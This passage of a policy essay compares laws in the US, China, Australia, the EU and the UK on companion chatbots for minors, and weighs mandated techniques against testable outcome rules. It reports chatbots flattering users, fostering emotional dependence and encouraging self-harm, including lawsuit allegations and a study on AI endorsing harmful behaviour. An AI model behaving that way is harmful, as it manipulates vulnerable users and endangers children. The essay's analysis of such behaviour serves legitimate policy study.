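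ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, calls the CHATBOT Act flawed in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) but supports its reliance on parents, who could set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and push notifications. ITIF argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, so it is better to let parents decide than to restrict the feature for every child. EFF disagrees about this bill too, and criticised it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), before the committee adopted its amendments. Relying on parents also means that a teenager whose parents refuse consent, or never respond to the request, could lose access to a chatbot that another family would allow.

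CHAT Act 2.0, from Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, addresses how to define a companion chatbot. ITIF found that Husted's original bill, ostensibly aimed at AI companions, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri. The new version divides chatbots into tiers. It would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

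Tiers let a legislature regulate a virtual boyfriend more strictly than a homework tool. They work less well if a child starts using the homework tool as a confidant, as the Raines say happened with ChatGPT, because the product may stay in the same tier. The protections that matter most in a crisis would need to apply in every tier that teenagers use.

The Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act alongside the CHATBOT Act. The bill would limit manipulative chatbot design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of minors' data to train models. The privacy group EPIC supports it, but EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed individuals' right to sue. Enforcement would therefore depend on public authorities, whereas California's SB 243 lets injured users sue.

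### The House package

Of these measures, only the KIDS Act had passed either chamber by August 2026. It combines several bills on children's online safety, including the SAFE BOTS Act, which Representative Erin Houchin introduced in December 2025. ITIF reports that the package, like many state laws, requires crisis referrals when users show signs of suicidal thoughts. It also reports that SAFE BOTS exempts chatbots that recommend products on retail sites. Another part of the package directs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to publish educational material on using chatbots responsibly.

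House Republicans advanced the package from committee in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed, Axios reported in *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. By June the parties had reached a compromise, which the House approved overwhelmingly, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

The Senate may not accept the House package. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called it "toothless". Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the main dispute is whether social media companies should owe a duty of care. The Senate's own Kids Online Safety Act would impose one. It passed committee on 5 August, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children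 Online* (Liu, 2026). The House's chatbot provisions could therefore fail over a dispute that is mostly about social media.

### Whether federal law would override the states

A federal statute can override state law by saying so, or because a company cannot comply with both. The GUARD Act would preserve any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as the federal one, so New York could keep its ban on flattery and Washington its hourly notice. But the bill's ban on children using companion chatbots would make some state rules less important. California's one-hour session limit for children, for example, would matter mainly for chatbots outside the federal definition.

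The parties split over the KIDS Act partly over state authority. Axios reports that Democrats objected to preemption language in the committee's version, which would override state law. A federal package that required only crisis referrals but overrode the states' broader rules would leave minors in New York and California with less legal protection than they are due to receive in 2027.

In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to recommend legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, but they may not propose overriding lawful state protections for child safety.

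The exception limits only what officials may recommend to Congress. The part of the order that creates the litigation task force has no matching exception, so the Justice Department could still challenge a companion chatbot law, for instance on the ground that it restricts speech. The order does not repeal any state law, and operators must keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### China's final measures

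The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules on AI companion services on 10 April 2026, the country's first according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not provide such interaction.

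The final rules differ in important ways from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment on 27 December 2025 in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The table compares that draft with the final text, using the Japanese translation in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
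|---|---|---|
| More than two hours of continuous use | Prompt the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
| Clear danger of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation; the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The operator intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Guardians' consent | Required for all minors who use emotional companionship services | Required under 14; virtual partners and relatives banned for all minors |

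China's two-hour reminder is a technique rule that applies to adults as well as minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the regulation's text applies it to all continuous use. Users who show signs of dependence receive a different notice, which reminds them that the content comes from AI.

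Dropping human takeover saves operators the cost of keeping trained staff available at all hours, but a suicidal teenager may receive only automated help until someone reaches her guardian. The duty to contact the guardian is stricter than California's, which an operator can meet by connecting the user to a helpline. China's article refers generally to protecting users' privacy but, unlike Adam's Law, has no specific exception for a child in danger at home.

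The final text loosens the consent rules for some teenagers and tightens them for others. A 15-year-old can now use a companion that acts as a mentor without a guardian's approval, but cannot have a virtual boyfriend even with that approval. The ban covers virtual "intimate relationships" and lists relatives and partners as examples, so it is unclear whether it includes a chatbot that acts as a best friend.

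Operators must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with reality reminders and options to limit usage time. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the minor's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The measures set no reminder interval or daily time limit for this mode. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* cited the similar provision in the draft as an example of how hard the rules would be to turn into concrete compliance steps.

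Besides mandating techniques, China's rules forbid content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence and damages the user's real relationships. They also require a safety assessment before launch, after major changes, and once a service has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the operator identifies and responds to people in extreme situations, and provincial officials review the reports each year. App stores must check a companion app's assessment before listing the app, so an operator that skips the assessment could lose its main way of reaching users.

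China's fines reach only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, compared with $250,000 for a single breach under the GUARD Act. But Chinese authorities can also suspend new registrations or order an operator to stop providing the service, which would cost a popular company far more.

### Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In Australia, industry associations draft codes that become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers them. Codes registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026 and cover AI companion chatbots. They require services to protect children from sexually explicit material and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, including through age assurance. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Because the codes target particular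 kinds of content, a chatbot would probably comply even if a teenager spent every evening in harmless conversation with it.

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for companion chatbots, but one of its prohibitions could apply to them. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressured a lonely 13-year-old to stop seeing her friends might violate this ban. An enforcer would have to prove both the distortion and the actual or likely harm, whereas under New York's law it may be enough to prove that the chatbot gave a forbidden reply.

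The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. They must then take proportionate measures against those risks. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of recommended measures, and a service that adopts the relevant ones counts as complying with these duties. A service can use other measures if it records what it has done and how this meets the duties. An operator with a better method of detecting distress can therefore use it before Ofcom revises a code, but loses the legal certainty of following the code.

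As Parliament passed it, the Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that users create and share with others, as on Character.AI, and to AI tools that search multiple websites or can generate pornography. A chatbot that only holds private conversations could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's illegal content duties to all chatbots. Those duties would cover conduct like that alleged in the Raine case, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, but they would not prevent a chatbot from making a teenager emotionally dependent, which is legal.

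## The case for mandating techniques

Nearly every American law on companion chatbots contains instructions that an engineer could implement directly, such as showing a notice every hour, displaying a helpline number, or ending a session after sixty minutes. Supporters of technique rules see this as their great advantage, because the operator knows what to build and an official can check it by opening the app. The operator is in breach as soon as a required notice fails to appear, so nobody has to wait until a child is harmed and then prove that the chatbot was responsible.

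Technique rules also take effect on a known date. Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The signing gave operators about nine months to build the hourly notice before 1 January 2027. Negligence law already applies to chatbots, but courts establish its requirements slowly. The Raines' suit against OpenAI, for example, is still undecided after more than a year.

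### Features instead of tone

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) states the case clearly. The libertarian think tank submitted it as testimony to the legislature on 26 February. Reason shared the aim of protecting minors but objected to making operators liable for "suggestive dialogue" or for "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". The bill defined neither phrase, so Reason expected lawsuits to depend on tone, context and intent, with inconsistent results. It also expected operators to block harmless conversations to protect themselves.

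Suppose a 14-year-old shows a chatbot her poem and the chatbot calls it wonderful. Whether the praise is excessive depends on the poem and the conversation. A cautious operator could avoid making that judgment by making its chatbot cold towards all teenagers, which legislators did not want.

Reason instead asked for "objective, and testable requirements" focused on concrete product features. Its two examples, the notice that the chatbot is not human and the protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, were already in the bill. The notice is the better example because anyone can see whether it appears, while finding out how reliably a protocol detects distress requires measurement. Washington's enacted law still lists excessive praise among its examples of manipulation.

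Business groups have complained about vague duties too. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told a House committee that the bill made companies liable for "outcomes they very simply cannot predict", as Sanford (2026) reported in *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*. Harris was criticising the whole bill, but her complaint is a weak objection to a required notice, because the operator fully controls whether it appears. In California, a coalition led by the state Chamber of Commerce objected to a proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. It asked instead for a ban on "specific, identifiable conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

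Precise rules may also be easier to defend in court. In its April 2026 analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, California's Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a requirement to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information generally survives a First Amendment challenge. The committee also thought that the bill's plain prohibitions on advertising to children avoided a problem with an earlier California law on children's online safety, which relied on subjective judgments about what might be detrimental to a child. Courts have blocked parts of that earlier law, partly for vagueness.

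### Companies that profit from engagement

Many legislators and child-safety groups favour fixed requirements because they do not trust operators to choose well. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of three legislators who wrote Adam's Law, said that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety for too long (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Senator Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate version of Washington's HB 2225 after decades in the technology industry, doubted that developers clearly understood what their own products could do (Sanford, 2026, *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*).

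Some evidence supports the concern about profit. The Assembly committee cites a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than human answers did. People who used the flattering systems trusted them more and were keener to use them again. An operator that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival that does not. Coglianese notes that airlines have a commercial reason to be safe, because passengers would stop flying with an airline whose planes kept crashing. A companion chatbot operator may face the opposite incentive, because flattery can harm users and still bring them back.

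An outcome rule would also bind a profit-seeking company, but only if someone could measure the outcome. A default setting is easier to enforce, and it does not depend on parents having the time to find it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". The one-hour session limit in Adam's Law protects a child whose parents never open the settings. If the law only required operators to offer a limit, that child would probably have none.

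Support for technique rules crosses the usual political lines. Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and the lead sponsors of the GUARD Act in Congress, which would mandate age checks, are a Republican and a Democrat. Reason wants definite rules to limit operators' exposure to lawsuits, and Bauer-Kahan wants them to limit operators' discretion. They would probably disagree about which techniques to require, because Adam's Law goes far beyond the notices and crisis protocols that Reason's testimony endorsed.

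Neither camp is united. CalMatters (2025) reported that Common Sense Media and another advocacy group, Tech Oversight, turned against SB 243 after amendments that child-safety advocates thought conceded too much to the industry. They instead backed AB 1064, the vetoed bill on foreseeable harm. Business groups have asked for more precision when a rule was vague, but they have also objected to precise rules as inflexible. The trade group TechNet, for example, attacked California's proposed time limits as a one-size-fits-all mandate that would also cover a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

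### When a technique rule is the better choice

The economic case for mandating a technique is strongest when the remedy is known, the firms are similar, the results are hard to observe and delay is harmful. Corrosion in steel pipelines meets the first two conditions. Coglianese explains that engineers understand the process and that a low-voltage electric current prevents it in a wide range of circumstances. US and Canadian regulators therefore require companies to use this current. They would gain little by asking each company to do its own research on corrosion.

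Chatbots meet some of the four conditions better than others. They look alike, since nearly all of them exchange messages in a scrolling conversation, and a notice or helpline link fits into any of them. But a ban on memory affects them very differently. A maths tutor, for example, is much less useful if it forgets last week's lesson. The results of a safeguard are hard to observe, particularly for suicide, which is rare and has many causes. Delay is also harmful, because many teenagers already use companion chatbots and would remain exposed during the years spent developing a better test. The condition chatbots meet least well is having a known remedy, which depends on the evidence for each safeguard.

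An outcome rule can fail if results are hard to observe. New Zealand adopted flexible performance standards for buildings, but they were so vague that regulators struggled to enforce them. Checking for a required device is much easier. The US offshore oil and gas regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, yet they carried out over 20,000 inspections a year by working through a checklist, sometimes at several facilities in a day. Canada's pipeline regulator could take nearly a year to audit one company's management systems. A state attorney general with no machine-learning staff is better placed to work through a checklist than to conduct that kind of audit.

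Small firms have reason to prefer specific instructions. When the US pipeline regulator extended a process rule to local gas networks, the rule covered hundreds of small utilities. Many said they had too few engineers to design a risk management system and would prefer prescriptive rules. The regulator eventually developed software to help small operators write their plans. Similarly, a chatbot start-up can copy a notice from the statute, but under an outcome rule it would have to find out which safeguards work. The larger pipeline companies preferred flexibility and worried that fixed requirements would keep out better methods. That risk is greater where technology changes quickly.

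### The third brake light

The centre high-mounted stop lamp is the third brake light on a car, usually at the height of the rear window. In October 1983, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule requiring it on all new passenger cars from the 1986 model year. The mandate is a useful precedent because the agency tested the lamp beforehand and then measured its effect for a decade.

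The idea behind the center high mounted stop lamp was that drivers would react faster to a brake light near their line of sight that they could not mistake for a turn signal. Laboratory and road research in the 1970s found that they did. NHTSA and an insurers' institute then ran trials with taxis in Washington and New York and telephone company cars in four regions. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) reports that cars with the lamp had 34% to 36% fewer rear impacts than similar cars without it.

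The effect proved much smaller once the lamp was standard equipment.

| Evidence | Period | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | Late 1970s | 34–36% |
| First evaluation, national sample of police reports | Summer 1986 | 15% |
| Second evaluation, eleven states | 1987 | 11.3% |
| Final evaluation, eight states | 1987 | 8.5% |
| Final evaluation, eight states | 1989–95 | 4.3% |

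Some of the fall reflects differences in the data. *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane, 1987) pointed out that taxi and company drivers had reported every bump, while police reports generally covered crashes above a minimum level of damage. This difference cannot explain the drop from 8.5% to 4.3%, because both figures come from the same states and method. That drop probably occurred because drivers got used to the lamps as more cars had them. The long-run figure seems reliable, since *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) found a 5% reduction in insurance claims from 1986 to 1991.

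The lamp also cost more than NHTSA had predicted. It added $13.60 per vehicle in 1994 dollars, against a forecast of $6.34 to $10.37. Even so, Kahane and Hertz estimated that once every car and light truck had one, the lamps would prevent 58,000 to 70,000 injuries and $655 million of property damage a year, at an annual cost of $206 million. On those figures, a reduction of about 1.4% would have covered the cost through avoided property damage alone, so the mandate would have been worthwhile even if the trials had overstated the benefit 25 times over.

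The argument for requiring a safeguard before anyone knows exactly how well it works is strongest for notices and helpline links, which cost little to build and take little of the user's time. It is weaker for a two-hour daily limit or a ban on chatbot memory, because these can also deprive teenagers of uses that are good for them. The argument also assumes that the safeguard does no harm, which may not be true of a message to a distressed child.

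The lamp prevented large numbers of minor collisions but had little or no effect on fatal crashes. Similarly, a chatbot reminder could be worthwhile because it gets many teenagers to bed earlier, yet prevent none of the deaths that led legislators to require it.

NHTSA learned all this because it had planned an evaluation. It published the plan along with the rule, and warned in it that the effect might change as the lamps became common. The agency could also compare newer cars with older ones on the same roads. If an operator turns on a notice for every minor on the same day, researchers can't make a similar comparison among its users, but they might be able to compare states with different rules, such as Washington, which requires a notice every hour, and Oregon, which requires one every three hours.

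### Box-ticking

Critics say technique rules reward companies for completing a checklist. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, calls Washington's requirements meaningful first steps but warns of "banner blindness", the tendency to overlook a message that is always there. According to the lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother, when he was using Character.AI the site already displayed a line telling users that everything its characters said was made up.

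Box-ticking does no harm if the required safeguard is useful. A carmaker that fitted the third brake light only because the law required it protected its customers as well as one that believed in it. The box-ticking objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that do not work, and those would be poor mandates even if every operator adopted them enthusiastically.

A minimum also leaves companies free to do more. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats, although SB 243 did not require it to. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would notify parents when its systems detected a teenager in acute distress, almost two years before the crisis duties in Adam's Law begin. But both companies acted after bereaved families had sued them, so the threat of liability may have motivated them as much as goodwill did.

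That threat remains as long as complying with the statute is not a complete defence. The National Law Review, writing about California's law on social media defaults, suggests that courts may hold a platform that offers only the statutory minimum to a different standard from one that offers stronger safeguards. The same reasoning could apply to chatbots, unless legislators adopt a safe harbour like the one Reason proposed.

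Some firms will go further than the law for commercial reasons, and others will do nothing until they have to. General Motors made the third brake light standard on most of its 1985 Cadillacs, a year before the rule took effect, but no other 1985 model had it as standard.

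## The case for requiring measurable outcomes

Supporters of outcome rules want legislators to set the result a companion chatbot must achieve and let companies decide how to achieve it. NHTSA took the other approach when it required carmakers to install a third brake light. It could instead have set a limit on how long following drivers took to notice that a car was braking, and let each carmaker meet the limit with a lamp or anything else that worked.

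Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace outcome-based rules to the Code of Hammurabi, which required shipbuilders to make ships watertight but did not prescribe how.

### The same protection for less money

An operator usually knows more than a legislature about what would make its own chatbot safer, and what that would cost. As an invented example, suppose a state wants to cut harmful replies to minors from 50 to 10 in every 10,000 test conversations. An operator can run a second AI system that screens each reply before the user sees it, or it can retrain the chatbot. Either method would bring the rate down to exactly 10 for both a small companion app and a large general assistant. The small app sends few messages, so screening is cheap, but it rents its model from another company, so retraining would be expensive. The large assistant sends many messages, which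 makes screening expensive, but its operator owns the model and can retrain it cheaply.

| Annual cost (invented figures) | Screen every reply | Retrain the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Small companion app | $1 million | $6 million |
| Large general assistant | $9 million | $3 million |

If the law requires screening, the two operators together spend $10 million a year. If it requires retraining, they spend $9 million. If it sets the limit of 10 and lets each operator choose its method, the app's operator screens, the assistant's operator retrains, and together they spend $4 million. Minors get the same protection in all three cases.

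The outcome rule saves money only because the cheaper technique differs between the two operators. If screening were the cheaper technique for both, a rule requiring it would cost no more than the outcome rule. The outcome rule also requires someone to count the harmful replies. In this example, if counting them adds more than $5 million a year to the verification cost, the outcome rule loses its advantage over the cheaper technique rule.

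An outcome rule also lets operators adopt better methods without waiting for an amendment. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) respond to a court's remark that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. They note that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper than lights. A carmaker could then use it in place of lights only if the rule required the driver to be able to see. Adam's Law requires chatbot memory to be off by default for users under 16, so an operator that found a way to make memory safe for them would still have to leave it off until a parent changed the setting. Under an outcome rule, the operator could turn memory on once the chatbot passed the test.

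In a related argument to Connecticut legislators, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) said that detailed rules on two-factor authentication (a password plus a second step, such as a texted code) would quickly have become outdated and might have blocked passkeys, a newer way of logging in. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the risk of lock-in but doesn't show how often it happens.

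Under an outcome rule, an operator gets no credit for a safeguard that doesn't work. If the rule limited harmful replies, for example, an operator that added Washington's hourly notice and changed nothing else would get credit only if harmful replies fell.

Technique rules can also favour particular suppliers. Montgomery and colleagues point out that a mandated technology has a guaranteed market, which gives its sellers a reason to lobby for the mandate. For instance, a law that accepted only one method of age assurance would benefit the companies that sell it.

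### What federal policy prefers

US government policy has favoured outcome rules for decades. President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 directs federal agencies, where feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". Montgomery and colleagues found that every later administration up to 2019 kept the order in place. They also quote Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, which calls performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards".

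The Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers most household goods, similarly requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to write its mandatory standards as performance requirements or as requirements for warnings and instructions. A chatbot law on this model could limit harmful replies and require a notice that the bot is not human, since that is a kind of warning. It probably could not set the length of a session.

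None of this binds a state legislature, and federal agencies often choose design standards. Montgomery and colleagues suggest possible reasons. Design standards may be easier to monitor and enforce, Congress sometimes calls for them, and businesses that would benefit may lobby for them. Agencies may also worry that a badly drafted performance standard will fail.

That worry is reasonable, given New Zealand's experience with vague building standards. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) calls the reasons for preferring performance-based rules "largely theoretical and conjectural", because researchers have produced little evidence on how such rules perform. The official preference therefore carries less weight than its long history might suggest.

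How easily a required outcome can be checked depends on how it is drafted. Coglianese and Nash contrast two rules for plants beside a railway. A loose standard requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility, while a tight one requires the plants to be at least three feet from the track. Both state a result, but an inspector can check the second with a tape measure. New York's ban on flattery is a loose standard, whereas a cap on harmful replies in an agreed test would be a tight one.

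### Medicine bottles, lighters and cigarettes

The US rules on child-resistant packaging are the closest precedent for an outcome rule that protects children from an everyday product. Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the regulator can require packaging that young children find hard to open, but it cannot prescribe a particular design. Manufacturers can use push-and-turn caps, squeeze-and-turn caps, blister packs or something new, provided that the package passes a test with real children:

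1. A tester gives the package to children of about four and allows them a fixed time to open it.
2. The children who fail watch the tester open one, and then try again.
3. The package passes this part if a high enough share of the panel cannot open it.
4. A separate panel of older adults tries to open the package and close it properly, and a high enough share of them must succeed.

The adult test stops a manufacturer from passing with a bottle that nobody can open. It also protects children, because an adult who struggles with a cap may leave it off.

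Cigarette lighters must pass a similar test, in which young children get a dummy lighter that produces a signal instead of a flame. Rodgers (1996) linked the packaging to fewer child deaths from prescription medicines, and Smith and colleagues (2002) linked the lighter standard to fewer fires started by young children.

Neither test requires perfection. A bottle can pass as child-resistant even if some of the children open it. Since 2005, cigarettes in Canada have had to put themselves out in at least 75% of standard tests, so up to a quarter can keep burning, according to *Cigarette ignition propensity, smoking behavior, and toxicant exposure*. Manufacturers can choose the method, and most have wrapped the tobacco in paper with less porous bands, which help put out a cigarette that nobody is puffing.

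Smokers' materials and open flames started 9,414 fires in Canada in 2002, which killed 94 people. The tobacco industry had known for decades how to make cigarettes less likely to start fires, but manufacturers had little reason to use that knowledge until governments set a standard. Some companion chatbot operators may be in the same position. If they already have good safeguards but lose users by deploying them, an outcome rule could work without any new invention.

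A product can pass its test without making people much safer. Rules on reduced fire risk cigarettes rely on a laboratory test of whether a cigarette goes out, which is only indirectly related to whether people die in fires. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents*, an Australian study, reports that several evaluations found fewer cigarette fires after such rules took effect, and that some found fewer deaths. But it also cites research by Bonander and colleagues covering all 50 US states, which found no significant effect on fire deaths, including those in fires caused by cigarettes.

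A chatbot test modelled on the packaging rules would also need two parts. In the first, testers would send messages like those of a teenager in crisis and count the replies that encourage self-harm. In the second, they would send messages like those of teenagers who are sad, curious or in need of ordinary help, and the chatbot would have to give useful answers often enough to pass. Without the second part, an operator could pass by making its chatbot end every difficult conversation.

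The comparison with child-resistant bottles is weaker in two respects. First, children can be asked to open a bottle in a test much as they might at home, but nobody could ethically recruit suicidal teenagers to see whether a chatbot harms them. Testers would have to use simulated conversations, which may not resemble real ones. Second, a bottle stays the same after it leaves the factory, but an operator can change its chatbot overnight, so a passing result would need to expire when the operator made a substantial change.

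### The test Connecticut dropped

Two states considered a stricter outcome rule, based on what a chatbot can do. A committee version of Connecticut's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB5 File No. 338* (2026), included such a test, but legislators removed it before the bill became law. Tobey and colleagues nevertheless report that Connecticut's law forbids operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions.

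As enacted, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets an operator offer a companion chatbot to a user it knows or has reason to believe is a minor if the operator has measures in place "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. Readers could understandably mistake this for a ban based on capability, because the headings in the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the amended bill still describe one, although its main text gives the new wording.

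Suppose an operator uses every safeguard its competitors use, and its chatbot still encourages a 15-year-old to starve herself. Under the committee version, the reply would prove that the chatbot was capable of giving it, so the operator could defend itself only by arguing that it could not have foreseen this. Under the enacted law, the operator can answer that its measures met the industry's standards.

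The definitions for the companion chatbot provisions do not specify those standards. Tobey and colleagues note that the Better Business Bureau, the Partnership on AI and Common Sense Media are all developing voluntary standards, and CCIA's letter mentions a 2025 international standard for the safety of online consumer services. Courts might adopt any of these. But if they adopt a list of techniques, Connecticut's provision will in effect require those techniques, and the industry will have had a large part in writing the rule.

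Legislators also dropped a requirement to prove results. Under the committee version, an operator could offer mental health services to a minor only if a licensed professional supervised the minor's use and the chatbot's developers had independent, peer-reviewed clinical trial data showing that it was safe and effective for specific conditions. The enacted law instead requires developers to use "clinical best practices" and establish clear lines of accountability, which they could do without showing that their chatbots help users.

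Enforcement became weaker too. The committee version allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and let users or their parents sue for actual and punitive damages. Under the final law, only the attorney general can enforce the protections for minors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains. The forum also notes that the law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence" or "disordered eating", so operators may struggle to tell which conversations it covers.

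CCIA had raised the same kind of objection to the bill's original ban on prioritizing validation of a user's beliefs over accuracy or safety. A legislature could address both this objection and CCIA's concern about lock-in with a numerical limit and a published test. Operators could then check their own compliance before launch and still choose their own methods, though the industry might not accept the number.

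### The bill California vetoed

California came closer than Connecticut to enacting a capability test. AB 1064 would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), gives the full list: encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating, drug or alcohol use, or illegal acts; offering therapy without a professional's supervision; engaging in sexually explicit interactions; discouraging the child from seeking help; validating the child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety; and putting engagement ahead of the required guardrails.

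The bill passed the Senate 31 to 6 and won final approval in the Assembly 60 to 8, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but argued that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He thought adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely and evaluate what it produces, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them away from it. He pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, as the framework for a new bill the following year.

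Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, disagreed, telling Axios that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe, beneficial uses (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). The bill's definition gives her some support, because it covered only chatbots that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator could have offered children a version without these features. For example, a tutor that remembers a pupil's algebra lessons but doesn't ask about feelings would probably have fallen outside the bill.

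But the features are common, and according to the legislature's analysis, the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships. A coalition led by CCIA predicted that companies would shut minors out of general assistants altogether to avoid lawsuits. So although the bill did not require a total ban, Newsom could plausibly fear that cautious lawyers would advise companies to impose one.

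The coalition gave examples of replies that an operator could not safely predict. A chatbot's tips on healthy eating would help most users, but might encourage someone with an eating disorder that the chatbot did not know about. A seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real. Another child might ask whether a sick parent is going to die, and a coldly accurate answer would be cruel. These examples show that some of the listed behaviours are hard to define. They are less persuasive against the ban on encouraging suicide, because reasonable people will usually agree about the worst replies.

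The bill's supporters had evidence that the worst replies were not rare. A coalition that included Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, reported that in its tests Meta AI, Character.AI and other chatbots "easily produce" sexual content and dangerous advice. Products that fail so readily would exceed even a generous limit on the failure rate, so a legislature does not need a ban on capability to catch them.

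### Capability and failure rates

A capability test is difficult to meet because a chatbot's replies depend partly on chance. The underlying model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can produce different replies. Training and filters make a harmful reply less likely, but not normally impossible.

If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and minors have ten million conversations with it each day, it will do so in an average of ten of those conversations a day. The chatbot is capable of this behaviour, and an operator that knows the rate can foresee it. Cutting the rate a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would reduce the average to one such conversation every hundred days, but the chatbot would still be capable of encouraging self-harm.

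An operator also could not prove by testing that the capability was absent. If *p* is the true rate of harmful replies, the chance that *n* independent test conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An operator that ran 10,000 clean tests could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A million clean tests would lower that limit to about 3 in a million, but no number of tests would lower it to zero.

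Courts might have read the word "foreseeably" in AB 1064 to exclude remote risks, as negligence law usually does. But operators would have learned where the limit lay only after years of lawsuits. In the meantime, they would have had a reason to test their chatbots less, because more thorough testing would have created more evidence that they could foresee the harm.

A permitted failure rate avoids these problems. Montgomery and colleagues draw on earlier work by Hemenway to divide a performance standard into a requirement that describes the quality the regulator wants, a criterion that sets the level of that quality, and a test of whether a product reaches that level. Both chatbot provisions have a requirement, but neither has a numerical criterion or an agreed test.

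| Rule | Requirement | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child-resistant packaging | Hard for young children to open, manageable for adults | A minimum share of each panel | Timed attempts by children and older adults |
| Canadian fire-safe cigarettes | Goes out when left alone | 75% of cigarettes | Standard laboratory protocol |
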